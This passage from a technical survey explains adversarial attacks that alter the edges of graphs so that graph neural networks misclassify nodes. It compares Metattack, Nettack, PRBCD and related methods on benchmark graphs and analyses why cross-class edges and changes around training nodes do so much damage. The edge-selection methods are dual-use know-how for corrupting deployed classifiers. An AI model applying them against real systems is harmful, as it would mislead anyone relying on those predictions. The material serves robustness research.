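3. Pair each node in one half with a node in the other so that the total similarity of the pairs is as low as possible. Similarity can mean closeness in the graph or the density of links between the nodes' communities.
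4. Add an edge between the two nodes of each pair.

Hussain and colleagues used the largest connected part of Cora, where a 5% budget allows 253 new edges. Structack uses these edges to join 506 nodes in pairs, which is a fifth of all nodes.

Its success varied widely between graphs. On Cora, the best version lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 78.4%, compared with 80.6% for random additions and 76.8% for Metattack. On Polblogs, it lowered accuracy to 75.3%, slightly below Metattack's 77.0%. On Citeseer, it lowered accuracy only from 71.9% to 71.3%, while projected gradient descent lowered it to 63.8%.

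Structack's main advantage is speed. Its fastest version took about three seconds on Cora, while Metattack took nearly eight minutes. But Structack is easier to detect because it concentrates new edges on the least connected nodes. On Cora, statistical tests on node degrees and on how densely each node's neighbours link to one another revealed the attack once it had changed more than 0.75% of the edges, compared with 7.5% for projected gradient descent.

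## How much accuracy do these attacks cost, and how reliable are the figures?

At a 20% perturbation rate, Metattack lowers a GCN's accuracy on Cora by almost 19 percentage points. Ai and colleagues measured this loss by training undefended models on the altered graph, and they repeated the test with four other models and two other citation networks. One of the models was the GAT from the previous section. SGC is a GCN without the ReLU, which makes it nearly identical to Metattack's surrogate. APPNP classifies each node from its own attributes and then spreads the predictions along the edges over many steps. GCNII is a GCN with many layers.

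The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs, in per cent:

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, 20% | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, 20% | Pubmed, clean | Pubmed, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.9 | 64.2 | 71.7 | 59.6 | 86.9 | 80.1 |
| SGC | 83.1 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 67.6 | 86.3 | 79.3 |
| GAT | 82.0 | 79.5 | 71.9 | 61.0 | 86.5 | 78.6 |
| APPNP | 83.2 | 61.3 | 71.4 | 53.4 | 86.1 | 78.4 |
| GCNII | 80.3 | 56.6 | 71.9 | 57.5 | 85.8 | 76.2 |

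The GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, but the results don't show that this reliably protects it. It lost only 2.5 points on Cora, but it lost 10.9 on Citeseer, almost as much as the GCN, and more than the GCN on Pubmed. GraD, at the same 20% rate, also lowered the GAT's accuracy on Cora to 74.4%. APPNP and GCNII had the largest losses on Cora and Citeseer, perhaps because they draw on more distant neighbours, so a false edge affects more nodes.

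Smaller attack budgets do less harm, but not proportionally. On Cora, the first 5% of changes lowered the GCN's accuracy by about six points, and each further 5% lowered it by about four. The main comparison includes no features-only classifier, so it doesn't show at what point ignoring the edges would have been better.

Large graphs seem to be at least as fragile. On ogbn-arxiv, the citation graph of 169,000 papers, PRBCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 66.9% to 54.8% with a 1% budget, to 34.6% with 5% and to 29.5% with 10%. A 1% budget allows about 11,700 changes, or one for every 15 papers. On ogbn-products, an even larger network of products, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 46.3% with a 10% budget. Metattack needed a 10% budget to lower the GCN's accuracy on Cora by ten points, but the comparison is loose because the attacks differ and a classifier on ogbn-arxiv must choose between 40 topics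 instead of seven.

### Disagreement between papers

The standard deviations in the table are all below one point, but results for the same attack can differ by much more between papers. Ai and colleagues reported that a GCN attacked with GraD at a 5% budget still had 81.5% accuracy on Cora and 72.0% on Citeseer, so the attack had almost no effect. Liu and colleagues, who designed GraD, reported 71.4% and 55.8%, and Peng and Xu reported 69.5% and 60.5%.

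The GCNs in Peng and Xu's and Ai and colleagues' experiments were about equally accurate on the clean graphs, so the gap probably comes from how each team ran the attack. It is large enough to change which attack appears stronger. GraD damaged a GCN more than Metattack did in the other two papers, but in Ai and colleagues' results on Cora at a 20% rate, the GCN was nine points more accurate under GraD than under Metattack.

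The figures for Metattack are more consistent. With a 5% budget on Cora, Ai and colleagues reported GCN accuracy of 76.7%, and Liu and colleagues, Peng and Xu, and Hussain and colleagues all reported between 75.2% and 76.8%. Only Xu and colleagues reported a lower figure, 70.4%.

### A benchmark with a naive baseline

Differences in procedure are also a problem for the figures on targeted attacks. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* tested seven of these attacks under one procedure. This took 453,461 training runs, more than three quarters of them for tuning the models.

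The attacker in these tests sees the graph and the training labels but not the victim model, so it relies on a surrogate. The researchers drew five random splits of each graph, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They tuned each victim on clean data, then chose 50 test nodes that it had classified correctly. They attacked these nodes one at a time, with a budget of one to five edges, and recorded how many the victim then misclassified. These rates aren't comparable with the accuracy losses above, because every target node was classified correctly before the attack.

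The attacks include Nettack, projected gradient descent, PRBCD and GOttack. FGA, the fast gradient attack, flips the edge with the largest gradient. SGA also uses gradients but searches only a small part of the graph around the target.

The seventh, L1D-RND, is a deliberately naive baseline with no surrogate and no gradients. For each change, it picks at random whether to add or remove an edge:

1. To add an edge, it draws a random sample of nodes that aren't neighbours of the target and links the target to the one with the most edges.
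2. To remove an edge, it draws a random sample of the target's neighbours and cuts off the one with the highest influence score. The score measures the total size of the attributes of that neighbour and the nodes around it.

The table shows how often a GCN misclassified the targets after one changed edge, in per cent.

| Attack | Cora, evasion | Cora, poisoning | Squirrel, evasion | Chameleon, evasion | ogbn-arxiv, evasion |
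|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 15.5 | 24.9 | 21.9 | 16.0 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 29.3 | 52.0 | 45.5 | 36.7 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 30.0 | 62.4 | 62.4 | – |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 23.5 | – |
| Projected gradient descent | 29.3 | 31.7 | 47.7 | 44.0 | – |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 | – |
| PRBCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 58.0 | 23.3 |

In evasion tests on Cora, the six optimised attacks succeeded roughly two to two and a half times as often as the baseline. Their success rates span about six points, but each has a standard deviation of around four, so one-edge tests on Cora can't establish which of the six is best.

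Flipping an edge at the target completely at random made the GCN misclassify 13.2% of the targets, the same share as the baseline. Ten of the 50 targets are the correctly classified nodes with the smallest margin over the best wrong class, so almost any change could cause some of them to be misclassified. The baseline's preference for well-connected nodes doesn't help much against a GCN, probably because the GCN's normalisation gives such neighbours less weight.

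Against PNA, a GNN that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours, changing one edge at random worked about as well as choosing it by optimisation. On Cora, the random change caused misclassification in 29.5% of cases, compared with 28.5% for Nettack and 33.2% for L1D-RND. Optimisation helped only when the attack could change more edges. With five edges, Nettack caused misclassification in 68.8% of cases and random changes in 39.1%.

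Nettack dates from 2018, but it had the best average rank on the three citation networks across all four undefended models and all budgets. In evasion attacks on Cora and Citeseer, PRBCD did better than Nettack against GCNs, which matched PRBCD's surrogate model, but not against the other models.

Poisoning did somewhat more harm than evasion. Averaged over the four models, Nettack's one-edge success rate rose from 26.7% under evasion to 32.6% under poisoning on Cora and from 26.1% to 34.8% on Citeseer, but fell by about one percentage point on Pubmed. These differences are much smaller than the one Zügner and Günnemann found for Metattack, presumably because a single edge hardly affects the weights. Some of the rise may not come from the attack, since retraining alone can change the predicted class of a node with a small margin.

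### How the choice of targets and victims affects the results

Nodes with few edges are much easier to attack. The researchers averaged the evasion results of Nettack, FGA and PRBCD over the four undefended models. On Cora, these attacks succeeded against 88% of nodes with one edge, 61% of those with five and 6% of those with 14. The decline is uneven, and the rates for some of the higher degrees vary widely. This pattern fits how a GNN averages over a node and its neighbours. If all the nodes involved have similar degrees, a new neighbour makes up about a third of the average for a node that had one neighbour, but only about a sixteenth for one that had 14.

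Most earlier papers chose targets as Zügner and colleagues did for Nettack, with ten high-margin nodes, ten low-margin nodes and 20 random ones. In a citation network, random nodes mostly have few edges. The benchmark's 50 targets are ten nodes each with the highest degree, lowest degree, largest margin and smallest margin, plus ten random nodes. This selection lowered success rates by an average of about 7 percentage points on Cora and Citeseer and 15 on Pubmed, compared with one that ignored degree. For PRBCD with two edges against a GCN on Pubmed, the rate fell from about 63% to 37%.

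The choice of targets changed the attacks' success rates much more than their ranking. In most comparisons, an attack's average rank moved by less than one place out of seven, and never by as much as two. Published success rates may therefore be considerably too high for well-connected nodes, even where the ranking is sound.

Tuning the victim had a less uniform effect, raising or lowering success rates by about five points on average. On Cora and Citeseer, tuned models were mostly easier to attack, and SGA's poisoning success against GIN, another common GNN, rose by an average of 15 points. On Pubmed, tuning made GraphSAGE more robust, and Nettack's poisoning success with five edges fell by 18.5 points. Tuning also lowered the naive baseline's success against GIN and GraphSAGE by about nine points on average, dropping it almost three places in the ranking. A test on untuned models would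 therefore have made the baseline look more competitive than it is.

Earlier evaluations often left out such checks. According to *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, the original tests of PRBCD included no comparison with Nettack or FGA, and the original tests of GOttack used only one data split.

### Heterophilic and large graphs

The ranking is very different on Squirrel and Chameleon. Nettack, the strongest attack on the citation networks, almost never succeeded against a GCN, while PRBCD and FGA succeeded on about 60% to 70% of the targets with a single edge. The naive baseline became competitive once it had more than one edge. With three edges on Squirrel, it succeeded on 72.8% of the targets, compared with 69.6% for PRBCD.

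Averaged over all seven attacks and the undefended models, one-edge attacks caused misclassification in 34.0% of cases on the heterophilic graphs and 27.8% on the citation networks. Five-edge attacks did so more often on the citation networks (52.2%) than on the heterophilic graphs (46.9%).

One edge has a surprisingly large effect on Squirrel, where the average node has about 76 links. The benchmark uses the original versions of both graphs, so a new edge may spoil the match between duplicate articles. But Nettack's edges would spoil it too, so this can't be the whole explanation. The baseline's results suggest that links to very well-connected articles may be especially harmful. The results also vary widely. The baseline's one-edge success rate on Squirrel was 24.9%, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

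On ogbn-arxiv, only SGA, PRBCD and the baseline finished within the 120-hour limit, and the researchers tested them on a single split. FGA and projected gradient descent ran out of memory, and Nettack needed about 21 minutes per target, compared with half a second for SGA. SGA was clearly the strongest. Its success rate against a GCN rose from 36.7% with one edge to 58.7% with five. PRBCD reached 39.3% with five edges, little more than the baseline's 36.7%. Against GraphSAGE, PRBCD did worse than the baseline at every budget of two or more edges.

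In Ai and colleagues' test, PRBCD aimed to lower accuracy across the whole graph. It could change about 117,000 edges, and it cut a GCN's accuracy on this graph to 29.5%. Its weak results against single nodes show that an attack's strength at one of these goals doesn't reliably predict its strength at the other.

### When an attack changes the right answer

All these figures rest on the assumption that a node still belongs to its original class after the attack. A person can check that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but graphs are much harder to inspect in this way. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) questions whether the assumption holds.

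They generated synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes so they knew the exact probabilities behind the data. Two nodes of the same class share an edge with probability 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%. An average node therefore has about 3.15 neighbours in its own class and 0.75 in the other, much as in Cora. Each node's attributes follow a normal distribution around the mean of its class.

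With these probabilities, Gosch and colleagues could calculate which class is more likely for a new node, given its attributes, its edges and the labels of the existing nodes. A classifier that always picks this class is Bayes-optimal, which means that no other classifier can make fewer errors on average. They used it as a reference. A changed graph counts as adversarial only if it meets three conditions:

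1. The victim and the reference agree on the node's class in the clean graph.
2. The reference gives the same answer for the changed graph.
3. The victim gives a different one.

A rough calculation shows that two added edges can change the reference's answer. Each neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of its own class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. At one of the attribute strengths that Gosch and colleagues tested, the attributes alone allow 76.5% accuracy, and typical attributes multiply the odds in favour of the correct class by about 3. A node with such attributes and a single neighbour from its own class then has odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of that class. If an attacker links it to two nodes of the other class, those odds are divided by 4.2², or about 18. The other class is then more likely, so a GNN that changes its prediction at that point is responding correctly to the evidence.

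Gosch and colleagues found that the usual attack budgets allow many changes of this kind for most nodes. They also found that every GNN they tested sometimes kept its original prediction after the other class had become more likely, which they call over-robustness. This accounted for a considerable part of the robustness measured by standard tests. By the same measure, a classifier that gives every node the same label is perfectly robust, because no attack can change its predictions. Combining the GNNs with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, significantly reduced over-robustness without reducing accuracy.

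The problem is probably most serious for targeted attacks on nodes with few edges. Five new edges can outweigh the evidence from a single original neighbour, so some of the very high success rates against such nodes may reflect a real change in the most likely class. Global attacks make fewer changes per node on average. At a 20% rate on Cora, the average node gains or loses less than one edge, although an attack may concentrate its changes on a small part of the graph.

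In many applications, the label doesn't depend on the edges. A paper keeps its topic when someone adds a false citation, and a fraudulent account remains fraudulent whatever it buys. The accuracy losses that Ai and colleagues measured are therefore real errors for anyone who relies on the predictions. But where even the best possible classifier would make the same error given the altered data, a better GNN would not help.

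## Why do a few edges between unlike nodes do so much damage?

A GNN layer roughly averages each node with its neighbours, so a few new edges can reverse the prediction. Suppose each node has a single attribute, either +1 or −1, and a layer predicts a class from the sign of the plain mean. If a node and its three neighbours all have +1, adding $k$ neighbours with −1 gives a mean of $(4-k)/(4+k)$, which turns negative at the fifth addition, as in the earlier Nettack example. Deleting edges has no effect here, because even with all three neighbours gone, the node's self-loop keeps the mean at +1.

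Now suppose the node's own attribute is −1, like a paper whose words suggest the wrong topic. Its three neighbours outweigh that attribute, and the mean is +0.5. The mean becomes $(2-k)/(4+k)$ after $k$ additions and $(2-m)/(4-m)$ after $m$ deletions, so both turn negative at the third change. Additions therefore work against both kinds of node, while deletions work only against nodes that depend on their neighbours to outweigh misleading attributes. Deletions are also limited by the number of edges the node has.

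The example also shows why nodes with few edges are easy targets. If a node and its $d$ neighbours all have +1, the attacker must add $d+2$ edges to make the mean negative, which is three for a node with one neighbour and 16 for a node with 14. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* found that success rates on Cora fall steeply as degree rises. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern on a network of products, using an attack guided by a language model.

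### The preference for cross-class additions

*What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains why gradient-based attacks mostly add edges between classes. It replaces the GNN with a vote in which a node takes the most common label among its neighbours, with confidence equal to that label's share of the votes. A target with $n_1$ neighbours in its own class and a smaller number $n_2$ in another class has a confidence of $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$.

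An attacker who can change edge weights by a small amount $\delta$ has two ways to lower this confidence. Adding a weak edge to the other class and weakening an edge to the target's own class give, respectively,

$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2+\delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n_1-\delta}{n_1+n_2-\delta}.$$

For small $\delta$, the addition lowers the confidence by about $\delta n_1/(n_1+n_2)^2$ and the deletion by about $\delta n_2/(n_1+n_2)^2$, so the gradient for the addition is $n_1/n_2$ times as large. With five neighbours in the target's class and one outside it, the gradient is five times as large. The advantage is smaller for whole edges. Adding an edge to a node outside the class lowers the confidence from 0.83 to 0.71, while removing an edge to a node in the class lowers it only to 0.80.

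Metattack mostly adds edges, even when a graph has about as many edges to remove as to add. Most real graphs are sparse, which could explain the preference for additions. Cora, for example, has almost 700 times as many unlinked pairs as edges. To test this explanation, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, built a synthetic graph of 300 nodes in two equal classes, with every pair linked within a class and no pair linked across classes. Additions still made up between 72% and 93% of Metattack's changes, depending on the budget. Every node in this graph has 149 neighbours of its own class, so removing a few hardly changes the average over its neighbours.

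Real attacks do more than add cross-class edges, which is all that the voting model, taken literally, predicts. When Zügner and Günnemann classified Metattack's changes on Cora-ML, 9.4% added edges within a class and 3.9% removed edges between classes, and both kinds of change should help the victim. The attacker may make them partly because it works with predicted labels, some of which are wrong.

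*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) found signs of this in successful one-edge attacks by Nettack. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, 423 of 424 attacks added an edge, and all of them reduced homophily. On a heterophilic network of patents, only 65% of the attacks linked the target to a node with a different true label, but all of them linked it to a node that the GCN had assigned to a different class.

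Zhu and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear GCN on a homophilic graph, that a change at the target can increase the attacker's loss only if it reduces homophily. The reverse doesn't hold, since many changes that reduce homophily do little harm. Experiments by Liu, Wang and colleagues also suggest that the number of cross-class edges is a poor guide to the damage. With a 5% budget on Cora, their attack lowered homophily from 0.744 to 0.702 and a GCN's accuracy from 81.7% to 68.7%. When they penalised the attack for reducing homophily, homophily fell by only 0.017, or 40% as much, but accuracy still dropped to 72.9%, so the attack kept about two thirds of its effect.

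The homophily figures are slightly odd. The clean value, 0.744, is lower than the usual 0.81 for Cora, and adding 5% more edges, all cross-class, would lower it only to 0.709. Liu and colleagues may have counted edges differently, but the comparison between their two attacks should still hold.

### Attack edges join nodes with different attributes

Nodes of different classes usually have different attributes, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* that attacks tend to link nodes with little in common. They measured this with the Jaccard similarity, which for two papers in a citation graph is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in at least one of them. Two papers with 20 vocabulary words each, four of them shared, have a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11.

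One example is node 200 in Cora-ML, which had three neighbours. Nettack removed its edge to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and linked it to two papers that shared no words with it. Similarly, a gradient attack on nodes that a GCN had classified with high confidence greatly increased their number of low-similarity neighbours.

To test whether these edges cause the damage, Wu and colleagues attacked 40 nodes in each of two graphs, then deleted every edge between nodes with zero similarity (no words in common) before retraining. The deletion raised a GCN's accuracy on the targets from at most 5% to between 60% and 82.5%, depending on the attack and the graph. On clean graphs, the same deletion changed overall accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Most of the harm in these tests therefore came from the deleted edges.

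These attackers didn't know about the filter, though. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* examined attacks computed against a GCN that uses it. These attacks changed edges between nodes with at least some similarity, and the edges were cross-class as often as in attacks on an ordinary GCN. An attacker can therefore avoid pairs with zero similarity and still choose nodes from different classes.

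Attacks also succeed on Polblogs, whose blogs have no attributes. Researchers give each blog a unique identifier instead, so all pairs are equally dissimilar. The attack therefore can't use differences in attributes and must rely on the labels and existing edges.

When nodes do have attributes, knowing how those attributes differ seems to help the attacker. An ordinary GCN surrogate obscures some of these differences because averaging makes nodes more alike. Liu and colleagues built a surrogate that also carries unaveraged attributes through each layer. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, their attack lowered a GCN's accuracy to 68.2%, compared with 75.0% for GraD. On Citeseer the two attacks were nearly equal, at 55.7% and 55.8%. The new surrogate differs from a GCN in other ways too, so the attributes may not account for all of the improvement on Cora-ML.

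### How much harm each added edge does

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, combine dissimilarity and degree in a single score. They call it link noise, and for a new edge between a target $u$ and another node $v$ it is

$$\text{LN}(u,v) = \frac{\text{DIS}(u,v)}{\sqrt{(|N_u|+1)(|N_v|+1)}}, \qquad \text{DIS}(u,v) = -\sum_c p_{u,c}\log p_{v,c}.$$

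Here $|N_u|$ is the number of neighbours of $u$ before the attack, counting $u$ itself, and $p_{u,c}$ is the probability that a surrogate GCN assigns to class $c$ for node $u$. The dissimilarity DIS is large when the surrogate confidently places the two nodes in different classes. The denominator comes from the GCN's normalisation, so for equal dissimilarity, a new neighbour that previously had one edge counts 2.3 times as much as one that had 14.

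The target's degree matters more than the attacking node's. In the simplified one-layer GCN that Fang and colleagues analyse, all of the target's original neighbours belong to its own class and have the average degree $\bar d$. Dividing the weight of the new edge by the total weight of the original neighbourhood gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{\bar d}}{|N_u|\,\sqrt{|N_v|+1}}.$$

Doubling the size of the target's neighbourhood halves the relative weight of the new edge, but $|N_v|+1$ for the attacking node must quadruple to have the same effect.

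Fang and colleagues tested the score in evasion attacks on 1,000 nodes per graph, adding as many edges to each target as it already had. The simplest attack added the edges with the highest scores. It fooled a GCN on 74.7% of the targets on Cora, compared with 90.4% for Nettack. A second attack used the score only to shortlist edges, then chose those that most reduced the GCN's confidence in the correct class. It reached 93.6%, even though it checked far fewer edges than Nettack. The score is therefore good for identifying promising edges but doesn't fully predict their effect. The simple attack calculates every score on the clean graph and doesn't account for how one new edge changes the effect of the next.

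The second attack linked its targets to nodes that had an average of 1.7 edges on Cora and 1.2 on Pubmed, compared with 4.1 and 4.5 across the whole graphs. The shortlist already favours nodes with few edges, which weakens this evidence. But Nettack uses no such shortlist, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests on two graphs with low homophily, almost all the nodes it linked to its targets had one or two edges.

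The tendency is less clear-cut in global attacks. Zügner and Günnemann found that Metattack only slightly favoured low-degree nodes. *EvA* (2025) introduced an evolutionary search for harmful edges and compared it with PRBCD. Both methods used most of their budget on low-degree nodes, but the evolutionary search did more damage while using more of its budget than PRBCD on well-connected nodes and on nodes the model classified with a large margin. An attacker who always picks the easiest nodes can therefore miss combinations that do more damage.

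### Training nodes and test nodes become different

Mixing unlike neighbours doesn't explain why Metattack does so much more harm than DICE's random cross-class edges, or why most of that harm comes from its effect on training. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack's new edges with the original ones by degree, centrality and the distance between the nodes they joined, but they found no clear difference and left open why the new edges were so harmful.

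Li and colleagues found that Metattack mostly changed edges involving training nodes. They labelled 10% of Cora's nodes for training and ran the attack with a 5% budget. Of the 253 changes, 13 were between two training nodes, 238 were between a training node and a non-training node, and two involved no training node. If the attack had picked pairs at random, about 19% of the changes would have involved a training node.

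Concentrating the changes in this way makes a small budget much more effective. If every node in a graph has four neighbours, 80% of them in its own class, then that class makes up 84% of the node's average, which includes the node itself. A 5% budget of cross-class edges, spread evenly over the graph, gives each node only 0.2 new neighbours. If training nodes are 10% of the graph and the attacker places all the new edges between them, each gets two new neighbours. Its own class then makes up only 60% of its average, while the share for test nodes remains 84%. The GCN learns to recognise classes from these diluted averages, then classifies test nodes whose averages are unchanged.

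Li and colleagues describe this as a distribution shift, meaning that the training data and the test data follow different distributions. For each class, they compare the distribution of the neighbourhood average $\tilde x$ among training nodes with its distribution among test nodes:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{train}}(\tilde x \mid y=c)\,\|\,p_{\text{test}}(\tilde x \mid y=c)\big).$$

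They prove that, for a fixed number of cross-class edges added among the training nodes, this shift grows as the training set shrinks. The proof assumes two classes, normally distributed attributes and the same degree for every node. They also prove that additions cause a larger shift than deletions, but only under certain conditions. With Cora's average degree and 10% of the nodes in the training set, these conditions hold only for budgets below about 4%, so the theorem doesn't cover most of the experiments.

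If the mismatch matters, the best place to attack should depend on which set is smaller. The next table shows where Metattack made its changes on Cora as the training set grew, at a budget of 10%. A density of 1 means an area of the graph received its proportional share of the changes. The last three columns give a GCN's accuracy in per cent.

| Share of nodes used for training | Density between training nodes | Density between test nodes | No attack | Metattack | Projected gradient descent |
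|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9 | 0.007 | 83.6 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 0.29 | 87.0 | 81.3 | 84.6 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 87.2 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| 70% | 0.63 | 1.6 | 90.0 | 81.9 | 89.6 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 8.9 | 93.7 | 79.4 | 93.5 |

Metattack concentrated on whichever set was smaller. It lowered accuracy least, by about four points, when the two sets were equal in size, and by 12 to 14 points when their sizes differed most. Projected gradient descent kept attacking the training nodes and became almost harmless once there were many of them. Citeseer showed a similar pattern, but on Polblogs Metattack lowered accuracy by more than 19 points whatever the size of the training set, so the mismatch probably doesn't fully explain the damage there.

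An ordinary edge between a training node and a test node alters both neighbourhoods. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues made Metattack's new edges one-way, so that only one end received information through them. The attack did more harm than the original version when only the training nodes received information, and much less when only the test nodes did. Altering both ends seems to weaken the attack because it shifts both sets in the same direction, which reduces the mismatch between them. DICE has the same weakness because it scatters its changes over the whole graph. Restricting those changes to the smaller of the two sets made it considerably more effective.

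With 20% of Cora's edges changed, a GCN was 60.3% accurate. Removing edges between dissimilar nodes throughout the graph raised accuracy to 73.1%. Removing them only around training nodes raised it to 74.6%, so the neighbourhoods of the test nodes evidently needed little repair.

Location accounts for only part of the damage. Li and colleagues ran two versions of Metattack that both aimed to raise the loss on the labelled nodes, but one ignored how edges affect the learned weights. With a 10% budget, the two versions distributed their changes almost identically, with about 430 between training and test nodes and just over 70 between training nodes. The full version lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 73.4%, and the other only to 79.9%. The damage therefore also depends heavily on which training nodes the attacker picks and what they are linked to.

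### What this means for evasion

In an evasion attack the weights are already fixed, so corrupting the neighbourhoods of training nodes is mostly a waste of edges. Li and colleagues compared two versions of projected gradient descent on Cora. One sums its loss over the training nodes and the other over the unlabelled nodes, using predicted labels:

| Nodes in the attacker's loss | Changes between two test nodes | Accuracy under evasion | Accuracy under poisoning |
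|---|---|---|---|
| Training nodes | 2 | 83.4 | 77.9 |
| Unlabelled nodes | 740 | 81.9 | 83.6 |

Accuracy on the clean graph was 83.6%. Each version did noticeable harm in only one of the two settings. The stated budget was 10%, but the counts add up to about 1,000 changes, or 20% of the edges. This applies to both versions, so the comparison between them is still fair.

This result may also explain why Peng and Xu found projected gradient descent harmless to a retrained GCN while Hussain and colleagues found it damaging. If one team's attack summed its loss over the unlabelled nodes and the other's over the training nodes, their results would differ in this way.

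Li and colleagues conclude that evasion is unlikely to do more harm than poisoning. They argue that test nodes usually far outnumber training nodes, so the same budget changes each neighbourhood less, and that a poisoning attacker can always copy an evasion attack by making the same changes around the test nodes. The second argument conflicts with their own results, in which the edges that lowered accuracy to 81.9% under evasion did no harm once the GCN had retrained on them, presumably because it adapted to the altered graph.

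Evasion can also do far more damage than it did in this test, which used the wasteful cross-entropy loss. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, PRBCD lowered the accuracy of a GCN with fixed weights by 18 points. So mixing unlike neighbours can do severe damage on its own, as long as the attacker directs the edges at test nodes whose predictions those edges can change.

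## What is the mutual-information account of an attack?

The explanations so far concern which nodes particular edges join, how much weight those edges carry and whether they alter training or test nodes. Ai and colleagues look for something that all structural attacks have in common. In their account, an attack lowers $I(A;Y|X)$, the information that the structure $A$ adds about the labels $Y$ beyond what the attributes $X$ provide.

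### The derivation

The argument starts from the data processing inequality, $I(f(X,A);Y) \le I((X,A);Y)$, and proceeds in five steps:

1. Assume that the GNN is so well trained that it extracts everything its input reveals about the labels. The two sides are then equal.
2. Split the right-hand side with the chain rule, which gives
$$I(f(X,A);Y) = I(X;Y) + I(A;Y|X).$$
3. Assume that the attacker wants the GNN's output to contain as little information about the labels as possible. The attacker then looks for
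$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta I(f(X,A+\delta);Y).$$
4. Apply the same split to the altered graph, which turns the attacker's problem into
$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \big[I(X;Y) + I(A+\delta;Y|X)\big].$$
5. Drop the first term. A structural attack changes neither $X$ nor $Y$, so $I(X;Y)$ is constant, and the attacker can lower only $I(A+\delta;Y|X)$.

Ai and colleagues state as a lemma that the essence of a structural attack is minimising $I(A';Y|X)$. They then derive from it the pairwise effect, the claim that an altered structure does the most harm when combined with the attributes it was built for.

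The two-clue example from the first section illustrates the lemma. An attribute that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and a neighbour's class that is right 80% of the time adds 0.10 bits. If an attacker adds enough cross-class edges that the neighbour's class is right only 60% of the time, it adds only 0.01 bits, while the attribute still provides 0.53.

The chain rule also works in the other order, starting with the structure:

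$$I((X,A);Y) = I(A;Y) + I(X;Y|A).$$

When the neighbour's class comes first in the split, the attack changes both terms. The information from the neighbour's class alone falls from 0.28 to 0.03 bits, while the attribute's additional contribution rises from 0.36 to 0.51 bits. The total loss is still 0.09 bits, because the attribute makes up for much of what the neighbour no longer provides. The claim that the attacker cannot change the attributes' share is therefore true only when the attributes come first.

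Ai and colleagues worded the lemma differently in their earlier paper, *SFR-GNN*, where they say an attack "contaminates" the mutual information between the altered structure and the labels. This suggests something different from minimising it, since contaminated information could be plentiful but misleading. But the mathematics is nearly the same in both papers. The earlier proof also ends with the attacker minimising $I(A';Y|X)$, which the paper calls contamination.

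The earlier proof briefly includes the other idea. In it, the attacker aims both to lower the information that the graph provides about the true labels $Y$ and to raise the information that it provides about a set of wrong labels $Y'$. The proof drops the second goal in the next line, and the result does not depend on it.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation needs a GNN that loses no information about the labels, on the altered graph as well as the clean one. Without that assumption, the split has a third term:

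$$I(f(X,A');Y) = I(X;Y) + I(A';Y|X) - \Delta, \qquad \Delta \ge 0,$$

where $\Delta$ is the information that the GNN fails to extract. An attacker could then succeed by raising $\Delta$, even if $I(A';Y|X)$ stayed the same.

Ai and colleagues describe the ideal GNN as one that predicts the labels perfectly. Taken literally, this is too strong, because if the GNN still predicted perfectly on the altered graph, the attack would have failed. The derivation requires only that the output preserve all the information about the labels that the input contains.

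In *SFR-GNN*, Ai and colleagues justify this condition by noting that most GNNs are either injective or approximately linear. An injective function gives different outputs for different inputs, so it preserves all the information. But averaging is not injective, because a node with one neighbour of value +1 has the same neighbourhood mean as a node with three such neighbours. A linear function can lose information too, since multiplying everything by zero is linear. The networks in their experiments reduce Cora's 1,433 word entries to 16 numbers in the hidden layer. Those numbers might preserve everything relevant to the seven topics, but the argument doesn't guarantee that they do.

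GCNs also appear to lose information in practice. If $\Delta$ were 0, a GNN's output would always be at least as informative as the attributes alone, because $I(A';Y|X)$ is never negative. But on the synthetic version of Cora with 10% homophily, a GCN was far less accurate than a features-only classifier.

The attacker's goal in step 3 is an idealisation too. None of the attacks described earlier computes mutual information. Metattack raises the cross-entropy, and GraD lowers the probability of the correct class. Writing $Z$ for the GNN's output, $q$ for its predicted probabilities and $p$ for the true ones, the expected cross-entropy is

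$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = H(Y|Z) + \mathbb{E}_Z\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y|Z)\,\|\,q(y|Z)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains about the label, and it rises exactly when the mutual information falls. The second term measures how wrong the predicted probabilities are. An attack can raise the loss by increasing either term.

A two-class classifier that is always 90% sure of the wrong class has a cross-entropy of 3.3 bits, compared with 0.15 bits for one that is always 90% sure of the right class. Both classifiers' outputs reveal the label completely, since anyone who knew the first was always wrong could reverse its answers.

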